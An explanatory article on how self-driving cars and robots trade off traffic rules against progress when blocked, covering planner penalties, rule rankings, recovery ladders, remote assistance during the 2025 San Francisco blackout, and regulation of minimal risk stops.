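A car that waits behind a parked van gives up progress towards its destination. If the only way round the van crosses a solid line, the car must either break the rule against crossing it or fail to arrive, so its designers have to decide in advance which matters more. They can assign a penalty to each violation, rank all the rules, or rank only some of them.

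### A planner that never looks far enough

Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 for each second of waiting and 60 for crossing the line. The van will stay all afternoon and the other lane is clear, so crossing has by far the lower total penalty. But the planner looks only 8 seconds ahead, where waiting has a penalty of 8 and crossing has a penalty of 60, so it waits. Each time it replans, it makes the same comparison, ignoring the time already lost because neither option can recover it. The car therefore waits until the van leaves.

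A planner that looked more than 60 seconds ahead would cross at once, but traffic forecasts are poor at that range. The planner could also add a penalty for still being stuck after 8 seconds, equal to the penalty for the further wait it expects. It would then cross if the van is likely to stay for more than 52 seconds beyond those 8.

A simpler fix is to raise the cost of waiting as the wait goes on. If the rate after t seconds is 1 + t/10, the next 8 seconds cost

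8 + [(t + 8)² − t²]/20 = 11.2 + 0.8t,

which reaches 60 at t = 61. The car crosses the line after about a minute.

The rising rate makes sense because the longer a van has been stopped, the less likely it is to leave soon. Each extra second of waiting adds a penalty of 1, but avoids the 60-point penalty for crossing if the van leaves in that second. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while the chance of the van leaving in the next second is above 1 in 60. Suppose 95% of vans that stop in the lane stay for 20 seconds on average, the other 5% are making deliveries that take ten minutes on average, and each kind's chance of leaving in the next second stays constant. At first the overall chance is about 1 in 21, so the car should wait. But most of the short-stay vans soon drive off, and a van that is still there is increasingly likely to be making a delivery. After about 77 seconds the chance falls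 below 1 in 60, and the car should cross, even though the penalty for each second of waiting has not changed.

### Constraints that bend at a price

When a planner has several hard constraints, its optimisation problem can have no solution. Engineers often avoid this by adding a slack variable, which measures how far a plan violates a constraint, and a penalty that grows with the violation.

Suppose a car passing a cyclist should move at least 1 metre to the side, and that moving y metres from the centre of the lane costs y². (These numbers are illustrative too.) With a slack variable s, the requirement becomes

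y ≥ 1 − s, with s ≥ 0.

The form of the penalty matters. If the penalty for a shortfall of s metres is 9s², the total penalty is lowest at s = 0.1, so the car gives the cyclist 10 centimetres less than it should, even when the road is otherwise empty. A larger factor shrinks the shortfall but never removes it. If the penalty is 9s, the car moves over by the full metre, because any shortfall would add more to the total penalty than it removes. In this example, any factor of 2 or more gives the same result. If a wall on the far side lets the car move over by only 0.7 metres, the car falls 0.3 metres short under either penalty, whereas a hard constraint would leave the planner without a solution.

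Adding a slack variable to a constraint lets the robot violate it for a penalty, which is acceptable for a painted line. For the distance to a cyclist, the designer might allow some slack but keep a smaller distance as a hard limit.

### Ranking the rules

With a strict priority order, the planner compares its options on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the second. In the case of the van, the options compare like this over the next 8 seconds, if the car needs 3 seconds across the line to get past:

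| | Contact with anything | Delay | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 8 seconds | None |
| Cross | None | None | 3 seconds |

Both options avoid contact. If the rule against delay ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car crosses. With the opposite ranking, it waits, and it will wait at every replan until the van leaves. A longer planning horizon wouldn't help, because no amount of delay can outweigh even a moment across the line.

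*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) contains a milder example of the rule order that freezes the car. Its planner ranks six rules. In order of priority, the car should stay out of a 10 by 4 metre zone around each other vehicle, not cross a solid line, not cross a dashed line, line up with the lane, stay above a minimum speed and stay below a maximum speed. The planner crossed the dashed line when changing lanes was the only way to avoid a collision, but it stopped when stopping was enough. The rule on minimum speed, meant to prevent needless stops, ranked below the lane rules. This ranking is reasonable for a short hold-up, but it would have kept the car waiting behind a vehicle that had broken down.

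The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. Suppose the designer ranks "reach the destination" above "don't cross a solid line", and the destination is ten minutes away. No 8-second plan reaches it, so waiting and crossing tie on the first rule, and the car freezes because only crossing breaks the second. If the first rule instead penalizes delay, the car won't freeze, but it will cross the line to save half a second behind a van that is about to pull away. A better first rule sets a limit, such as "never stand behind an obstacle for more than 60 seconds". With 8-second plans, the planner first predicts a breach after 52 seconds, and the car crosses then.

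The highest rule in a strict ranking can also freeze a car. If that rule is to minimize the probability of a collision, staying parked will satisfy it better than almost any trip. So the designer still has to choose an acceptable level of risk, though the ranking may make that choice easier to overlook.

Weights can reproduce a ranking if each rule is either kept or broken. With six rules, weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because each is larger than all the lower ones combined. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* uses a version of this idea to turn its hierarchy into a single score. This fails when a violation can grow without limit, as waiting does. If crossing the line has a fixed penalty of 60, the penalty for a long enough delay will always exceed it, so a planner that predicts such a delay will cross.

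### Rulebooks

Six rules are easy to rank, but a real car has many more, and some pairs have no obvious order. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which is owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the car keeps the rule and higher for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of these rules with a partial ranking, so one rule may outrank another, the two may be equal, or they may be unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules, in which two are equal but unranked against a third, and another ranks last.

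Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

for every rule on which x scores worse than y, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better.

For instance, suppose the car can either stay in its lane and pass 20 centimetres closer to the van than it should, or keep its distance and spend 3 seconds across the line. If the rulebook leaves these two rules unranked, neither outcome is better than the other. If it ranks clearance above staying in lane, crossing the line is better.

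Leaving some rules unranked is useful because the demands on a car come from different sources, including law, ethics and local culture, as Censi and colleagues note. A company might write a general rulebook and let each country fill in the missing priorities. Censi and colleagues show that this is safe, because adding a priority between two unranked rules can settle an open case but can't reverse a judgement the rulebook already made. So a national regulator could decide whether clearance or the line comes first without changing the rule that people come before both.

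When the rulebook doesn't rank two options, the car still has to choose one. Either is acceptable, but a planner that chooses again every tenth of a second could alternate between them, so it also needs a penalty for switching.

### Breaking as little as possible

A ranking only orders outcomes from better to worse, while minimum-violation planning searches for a path that reaches the goal with the least serious violations. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, introduces the method with the example of a car that should avoid collisions, stay on the road, keep clear of other vehicles and stay in a correct lane. The planner assigns a penalty to each violation and tries to minimise the penalties.

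*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) presents an algorithm for a task that cannot be completed without breaking some safety rules. The algorithm tries many possible movements and keeps improving the path that breaks the rules least. In a test on a Singapore campus, a self-driving golf cart using the algorithm left its lane to overtake a stalled vehicle and then returned to it, whereas a planner without road rules would have cut through the oncoming lane to reach the goal.

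A minimum-violation planner penalizes every extra moment the car spends out of its lane, which leads the car to return. This is an advantage over a cruder method, in which a timer switches off the lane rule. Once the rule is off, nothing makes the car go back, and the shortest route may run along the wrong side of the road.

However, the method awkwardly assumes that the robot must reach its goal, even if it has to break rules to get there. If collision avoidance is one of the rules it can break, as in the survey's example, and every path to the goal includes a collision, the planner will look for the least bad collision. A car on a public street must be able to give up the trip instead.

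*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* relaxes its rules in order, starting with the least important. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a strict ranking with signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that involve time. A designer can use it to write that a car crossing the line must be back in its lane within ten seconds. The notation also provides a measure of how far a movement falls short of a requirement, so a ranked planner can compare two paths that break the same rule.

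### Ladders in real software

Many working robots use a simpler method. They detect that they are stuck and then try a fixed series of remedies, which engineers can test one by one.

Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2, the newer generation of ROS, begins with a progress check. By default, a robot that is following a path must get half a metre away from a reference point within ten seconds, after which its new position becomes the reference. If it fails, Nav2 clears the map of the robot's immediate surroundings and tries again. If that doesn't help, it works through a list of recovery behaviours, returning to normal navigation after each one:

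- clear the remembered obstacles from both the local and the overall map;
- spin a quarter turn;
- wait five seconds;
- back up 30 centimetres.

In the default setup, Nav2 allows six of these recoveries, so it goes through the list once and starts again before it reports failure.

None of the four steps permits the robot to hit anything. Spinning gives the sensors a fresh view, waiting gives people time to move, and backing up makes room to turn. Clearing the map removes recorded obstacles that may no longer be there, such as a person who has walked away. The sensors put back whatever they can still detect, but a glass door or a low pallet below the laser beam may not reappear on the map. Discarding this information can be as dangerous as relaxing a rule.

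The progress check is also imperfect, because it detects freezing well but misses large oscillations and loops. A robot that keeps driving a metre forward and a metre back always passes, as does one that circles the building.

By November 2007, driverless cars could relax traffic rules in steps when their way was blocked. That month DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge at a former air base in Victorville, California, where driverless cars had to complete missions in a mock town among one another and cars with human drivers. Stanford's car Junior, which came second, normally kept to its lane. If something partly blocked the road, it could stop, wait for oncoming traffic to pass and cross the yellow line. If it was stuck in a jam, it could switch to a planner that ignored some traffic rules and aimed for any point on its route 20 metres ahead. As a further step,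 it could aim for a point on a different road and plan a new route from there. Collision avoidance stayed on throughout.

Junior's team later reported that the car almost never used these exceptional modes in the final, largely because the organisers paused it when it faced a traffic jam. The race was therefore a weak test of them, although the team had tried them extensively beforehand.

Boss, Carnegie Mellon University's winning car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, kept a count of its failed attempts. After each failure it chose a new temporary goal, and it could use the planner meant for car parks, which didn't have to follow a lane. When it succeeded, the count went back to zero. The designers wanted a sequence of goals that never repeated, however often the car failed, since a repeating sequence can leave a car cycling through the same failed attempts.

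### When the wrong rule gives way

One of the first collisions between two full-sized driverless cars happened in the same race. Cornell's car, Skynet, had been stopping and starting near a junction. MIT's car, Talos, came up behind it, pulled left to pass, and cut back towards its lane as Skynet began to move. They collided at low speed, and both finished the race.

The two teams analysed their logs together and identified three contributing factors. Talos had trouble detecting slow-moving vehicles, neither car predicted what the other would do, and the motion planning gave too much weight to lanes relative to the distance to other vehicles. Skynet's hesitation made the first two problems worse. A car that has stood still for a while looks much like a fixed obstacle, which is usually safe to pass, but the car could drive off at any moment.

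The remaining factor was that Talos put returning to its lane ahead of keeping its distance from Skynet. Returning promptly is good driving on an empty road, but Skynet could move. Talos had already broken the lane rule to pass Skynet, and it should have stayed out of its lane longer to leave more space.

In a more recent case, a passenger's video from Austin, which surfaced on 17 August 2026, shows a Tesla Model Y robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat in a small triangular area that plastic posts close off from traffic. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026), the car stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and sat for a while. Then it pushed through the flexible posts with a thud and drove on. Nobody was hurt. The posts had been there since at least February 2024.

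The car could have left the way it came in if the road behind it was clear. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* describes it as unable to reverse out, but the video shows it backing up once, and the article says only that the car was presumably aware of being stuck. Electrek thinks the car detected the posts, because it stopped for them several times, and then made a bad decision. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* suggests instead that it failed to identify a fixed obstacle. The repeated stops make Electrek's explanation more likely, but the car may have stopped for another reason, such as to wait for instructions.

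It is also unclear whether the car made the decision. Electrek criticises the software for choosing to drive through, but acknowledges that the video can't show whether a remote operator was involved. TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms* doesn't settle this either, and The Next Web points out that nobody outside Tesla knows. The pause before the car hit the posts fits either explanation, since a timer may have run out or a remote operator may have needed a moment to connect and look at the cameras.

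Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its stuck cars. According to a crash report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a car stopped in Austin in January 2026, and a remote operator then took control and drove it straight ahead into a crash at 9 miles per hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a crash in July 2025, when the safety monitor in the car asked for help and a remote operator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence. In May 2026, a robotaxi stopped on a dead-end road in Houston, and the remote operator who tried to get it out drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

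By November, five crashes had been reported after a remote operator took over. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blogger's analysis of the NHTSA data, finds that in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. The car in Austin was in the same situation, so a person may well have driven it through the posts. But these are only the rescues that ended in a reported crash. Nobody can work out which explanation is more probable without knowing how often operators step in and how often the software gets the car moving again without help.

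It is unknown whether software or a person was moving the car when it hit the posts. A crash report might settle the question, if Tesla filed one, but only if it included a description of events. Motorhead notes that Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five remote-driving crashes, and in two of them did not list the remote operator in the field for the driver. Only the written narratives showed that a person was driving. None of the five is known to be the collision with the posts.

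### What a ladder should never relax

If a van hasn't moved for a minute, it is more likely to be parked, so a car waiting behind it can reasonably treat it as something to drive around. But the wait is not evidence of whether the oncoming lane is clear, whether a post will bend or who is standing behind the post, so rules that depend on those facts shouldn't loosen with time. However long a car has been stuck, it should still check for oncoming traffic before crossing a line, and it should never count an obstacle as gone just because it is inconvenient.

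A ban on hitting people belongs in the same group, but a ban on touching anything would be too strict, because an overhanging twig could then stop a car indefinitely. A workable rule might allow contact only with a short list of things that the car can confidently identify as harmless. Electrek's concern that Tesla's car can't tell plastic from concrete is a guess about the software. Even a car that could tell them apart would have to avoid the posts in Austin, because somebody put them there to keep traffic out.

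A ladder of rule relaxations also needs a last step that relaxes nothing, such as asking a person for help or entering a minimal risk condition. If the car responds to every failure by relaxing its rules further, it will eventually make an exception that it should not make. Police directions that override a traffic signal need separate treatment, because a car that follows them isn't making an exception on its own authority.

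Lawmakers have decided which rule takes priority in some conflicts. Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, if this is necessary and the road is clear. A car programmed not to cross even then follows a stricter rule than the law, and its designers should add the exception before adjusting weights.

Where the law doesn't specify which rule to give up, the company decides through its settings, even if it doesn't mean to. Regulators could check that decision more easily if it were written as a ranking. An official who reads that a car may cross a solid line after standing for a minute can object, or ask for two minutes. If the settings instead give waiting a penalty of 1 per second and crossing a penalty of 60, the official would probably expect much the same behaviour, and would have to know about the 8-second planning horizon to realise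 that the car will never cross.

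## What happens when a stuck vehicle asks a person for help?

A car that isn't allowed to cross a solid line on its own can ask a person for permission. Robotaxi companies employ small teams of remote staff, sometimes on another continent, to answer such questions. This works well as long as cars get stuck at different times and for different reasons. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars sent the same question on the same evening, and the remote staff couldn't keep up.

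### From the request to the answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote assistance works. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), described similar procedures. A vehicle requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo wrote that its cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed without it, as an extra check. Software then assigns the request to a free agent with the right training.

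Waymo's agents get live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors have picked up, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. Zoox's staff can also see the car's next planned move.

The simplest answer a human agent can give is a confirmation, but the agent can also suggest a path around an obstacle. Motional's cars propose a plan, which the agent approves or replaces with another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. The car then checks the advice against its surroundings. Waymo describes one car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

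This check doesn't catch every mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

Vehicles behave differently while they wait for an answer, depending on the company and the question. Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers, but one that asks for confirmation at a dark traffic signal stays where it is until an agent responds. Motional's cars come to a safe stop before they ask. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

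### Advice, remote driving and roadside crews

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car. Tesla allows this as a last resort. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. According to Tesla's letter, this lets the company move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. The crashes in Austin and Houston showed that the remote operator can also make things worse.

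Transmission delay matters more for remote driving than for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. A quarter of a second hardly matters to a stationary car waiting for a yes or no, though a long queue for an operator does.

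Waymo has never used remote driving, but if a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training.

If remote help fails, somebody has to go to the car. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters with a robotaxi in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

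### Staffing and request rates

The letters from February and March 2026 give some of the rules but few numbers:

| Company | May a remote person drive? | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | The car looks for a place to pull over if it loses the link |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Aurora | No | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre |
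| Zoox | No | The car can pull over without help |
| Motional | No | The car moves to or stays in a safe position if it loses the link |
| Nuro | No | The car comes to a safe state if it loses the link |
| May Mobility | No | Not stated |

Waymo treats its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, but it wrote in its letter that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, or fewer if some of the cars are parked. Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they take to review the scene. The other companies gave no comparable staffing figures, and all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help.

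California's filings fill part of this gap. Hubbard's figures for July to September 2026 come to 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles in the state. In February, when Waymo wrote its letter, its whole fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. If the later California rate had applied across the fleet, it would have had about 117 assisted stops an hour, fewer than two for each agent on duty. The real workload is higher, because agents also answer cars that haven't stopped and do other jobs, such as checking whether a cabin is clean. Even so, agents probably have time to spare on an ordinary day.

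### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. At some signals, they asked for confirmation before crossing.

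Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, but says its cars had no notable trouble at junctions in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an agent replied. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

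According to the city's records, the trouble seems to have started earlier and lasted longer. Firefighters had to deal with a Waymo blocking traffic at 2:20 p.m., and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Dispatchers had run into similar problems on 8 June 2025, when five calls got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

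It is also unclear who prompted the suspension. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned a Waymo chief executive that Saturday to ask the company to remove its cars immediately, and that Waymo may have acted in response.

Some accounts of the blackout, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, since Waymo logged 1,593 long stops among 829 cars. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or a tow truck retrieved the car in 62 cases. Waymo knows of two more cars that first responders moved, while the city's records show at least four.

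Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, he said, and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The software also contributed to the stops, although that argument is persuasive about the suspension. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. A rule made the cars wait for a person, however long the person took. Many of the cars would still have stopped if every component had worked as specified, so by that test their stops came from a conflict between progress and caution, and the shortage of answers prolonged them.

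### A queue of cars

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Together the assistants can answer 2,400 requests an hour.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes about 500 requests an hour. At any moment, about 4 cars are stopped, all already talking to an assistant. If the requests are independent, only about 2 in 100 million find every assistant busy. A manager might reasonably conclude that the team is too large, because with ten assistants only about 1% of requests would have to wait.

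Then the power fails, and each moving car asks for help five times an hour. A car that is already waiting sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the moving cars, M, send requests only as fast as the assistants can answer:

5M = 2,400, so M = 480.

The other 520 cars are stopped. Since the assistants clear 2,400 requests an hour, each request takes 520/2,400 of an hour, or 13 minutes, though an assistant still spends just 30 seconds on it. The queue builds quickly, with nearly 300 cars stopped after ten minutes and almost 480 after half an hour.

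Staffing for the average number of requests works when cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a delivery van. These problems rarely coincide, and a large fleet evens out the variation. A blackout affects all the cars in an area at once, so a larger fleet produces a larger surge of requests. In the example, the team can handle nearly five times the usual request rate, but at ten times the usual rate more than half the fleet is stopped.

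### Was it only the number of requests?

The published figures don't fully explain Waymo's backlog. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could have confirmed all 7,000 crossings in about 50 minutes, and the crossings were spread over many hours. The comparison is rough, because 70 is the staffing figure for February and the agents also had to help cars in other cities. But something else probably slowed them down. Requests from chaotic junctions may have taken several minutes each, few agents may have had the right training, or the same cars may have sent repeated requests.

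SFMTA has asked for more data, and Waymo has not published how many requests it received, how long they waited or how many agents were available. Waymo initially withheld even the number of stops, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). At a hearing in March, its representatives still would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

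Before Waymo mentioned a backlog, Smith had suggested that wireless communications might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the assistants recommended, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly. He has observed that companies often lack good systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo has since told the city that it created a kind of triage for operational problems, which is consistent with bad queue management but doesn't confirm it.

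The role of mobile networks is unknown. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo didn't mention them when it explained the causes to the state. Waymo's cars are supposed to pull over if they lose the connection. A congested network could be harder to handle, because a car might stay connected while its camera views arrived late.

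Smith also questions how to classify a car that waits like this. Under the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car must handle a problem without a person, while a level 3 car may rely on one to take over. Smith argues that a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, level 3 is arguably the better label. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies.

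### Ways to shorten the queue

The same illustrative fleet, with each moving car asking five times an hour, can be used to compare remedies:

| Change | Cars standing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | |
| Cars ask twice an hour instead of five times | About 18 | Cars make more decisions without a check |
| Cars stop waiting for an assistant after 60 seconds | About 95 | The default has to be safe without advice |
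| Assistants first answer cars that block a lane | 520, but only about 4 in a lane | Everyone else waits longer |
| The company withdraws half the fleet early | About 35 | Passengers lose rides, and the cars need somewhere to park |

Asking less often gives the best result here, and Waymo has chosen this remedy for blackouts. It can now mark a region as without power, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests at dark signals. The remedy doesn't help with an unanticipated problem that affects many cars at once. It also removes a check that may sometimes have prevented a mistake, for example at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic.

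A timeout also works for unfamiliar problems if the car has something safe to do next. In the example, nearly half the requests go unanswered, and the cars that sent them proceed on their own. At a dark signal, a car could treat the junction as a four-way stop but still check that cross traffic has stopped. In other situations it might pull over. Waymo's cars had a default for a lost connection, but at dark signals they apparently had none for when the connection worked and nobody was free to answer.

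Giving some requests priority changes which cars wait, but doesn't shorten the queue. If a fifth of the requests come from cars blocking a lane, about 104 of the 520 standing cars are in a lane at any time. That falls to about 4 when assistants answer those cars first. The other cars then wait about 16 minutes instead of 13, which matters little if they are at the kerb. In a jam, the system would also have to recognise that some robotaxis are blocking others.

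Early suspension would only slightly reduce the number of cars moving. With 500 cars on the road, about 465 would be moving, compared with 480 when there were 1,000, because most of the withdrawn cars would otherwise have been standing in traffic. But timing matters, because cars driving back to the depot pass more dark signals and may ask for help at each one. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, which should let it react faster than in December, when it took 55 minutes. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

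The company could also hire more assistants. In the example, 45 assistants would reduce the number of standing cars to about 43, but only about four of those assistants would be busy on an ordinary day.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu began stopping across Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

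Police blamed a "system failure", and the cause was still under investigation the next day, according to GDN Online. If the police were right, a fault stopped these cars, whereas many of the San Francisco cars were waiting for permission. The police's description is too vague to show what failed or why one failure stopped so many cars.

In both events, help became hard to reach just when many people needed it. A passenger surnamed Lu was stuck on a ring road for nearly two hours. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he describes the car's emergency call system as useless, and his video shows it repeatedly hanging up. He eventually got through on a customer service number. If the cars' own systems had failed, a timeout or a better queue for advice wouldn't have helped. The cars would have needed a way to pull over that didn't depend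 on the failed part, and the fleet would have needed enough crews to collect any that still couldn't move.

### What operators have to do

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives 1 July as the start date for the emergency provisions. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and if an emergency official closes an area to driverless cars, the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.

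The second limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. California law requires a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid such an area. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department revised its definition of the area after comments that the draft went beyond that law. Cars inside must still leave, and a company whose cars don't may face permit restrictions. But a car waiting for advice in a junction may be unable to leave.

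Under the 30-second limit, the 53-minute call would have been a violation. The limit doesn't cover requests from the cars, so a company could answer every fire department call on time while its cars waited 15 minutes for advice.

The rules also require remote drivers to hold a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must report when their driverless cars become immobilised, but the definition depends on manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away. It would probably cover the 62 retrievals during the blackout but not the 1,500 or so long stops after which the car drove on, although the state's other regulator, the CPUC, already collects data on those stops.

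San Francisco has asked California to go further, with mandatory emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, joint exercises with the city, and access to data on when and where vehicles stop. In its reply, Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current proceeding. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says there is no federal standard for remote assistance.

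Germany regulates the exchange between the car and the person more directly. Under its road traffic law, as amended in 2021, a driverless car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It must then propose manoeuvres to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to allow one. The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. Once the car has stopped in this way, the supervisor must, without undue delay, contact the passengers and arrange whatever is needed to protect traffic.

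The German law specifies what the car must do while it waits for an answer. It sets no limit in seconds on that wait, so it doesn't guarantee a quick answer either.

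## How dangerous is standing still?

Leaving a car to wait for an answer makes sense only if the waiting car is reasonably safe, and often it is. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 30 miles per hour has nine times the energy it has at 10. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that the average pedestrian hit by a car has a 10% risk of dying at 23 miles per hour and a 50% risk at 42. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and stopping also gives it time to detect more of its surroundings, such as a cyclist half hidden behind a van who may ride into view.

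No robot can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because somebody may run into it. Roboticists therefore often settle for passive safety, which requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a person could step out 5 metres ahead of a delivery robot and walk towards it at 1.5 metres per second, and that the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed v it needs v/2 seconds and v²/4 metres to stop, while the person covers 0.75v metres. Passive safety then requires

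v²/4 + 0.75v ≤ 5,

which limits the robot to about 3.2 metres per second, ignoring any delay before it brakes.

The same robot could stop abruptly in front of a cyclist and still be passively safe. A cyclist who rides at 6 metres per second, takes a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 10.5 metres to stop. If the robot stops 5 metres away, the cyclist hits it. A stricter requirement, passive friendly safety, makes the robot stop early enough for others to avoid it. Stefan Mitsch and colleagues proved in 2017 that controllers for ground robots can meet either requirement, given assumptions about how the obstacles move. But both requirements only cover collisions, so a robot can satisfy them while blocking a fire station's exit for an hour.

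### Where a car may come to rest

The usual definition of a minimal risk condition comes from J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving. The 2021 edition defines it as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its current path or after a longer manoeuvre out of the traffic, so a stop in a live lane can qualify. But J3016 only defines terms, and a stop can fit the definition without being one that a regulator should accept.

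United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, originally had the car slow down within its lane and stop with its hazard lights on. A 2022 amendment added lane changes, which let a car reach the hard shoulder. German law is stricter, at least as written, because it defines a minimal risk condition as one that gives other road users the greatest possible safety, with due regard to the traffic. A car that stops in a fast lane beside an empty shoulder would probably not meet that definition, though it could meet SAE's.

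"Minimal" is also relative to what the car can still do. If its steering has failed, stopping in the lane may be its best choice. If it is only waiting for permission to cross a painted line, the same stop is harder to defend, because the car can probably reach a better place to stop.

### Traffic from behind, and trains

In a collision with another vehicle, the difference in speed matters more than the speed of either. If two cars of equal mass m collide and end up moving together, the energy that goes into damage and heat is

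¼m(Δv)²,

where Δv is the difference in their speeds. Take two cars of 2,000 kilograms on a freeway, one of them approaching from behind at 30 metres per second. If the front car has stopped, this energy is 450 kilojoules. If it is still rolling at 15 metres per second, the energy is a quarter of that. Stopping protects people in front of the car at the expense of people behind it, so a car on a freeway may do better to keep rolling slowly to the next shoulder.

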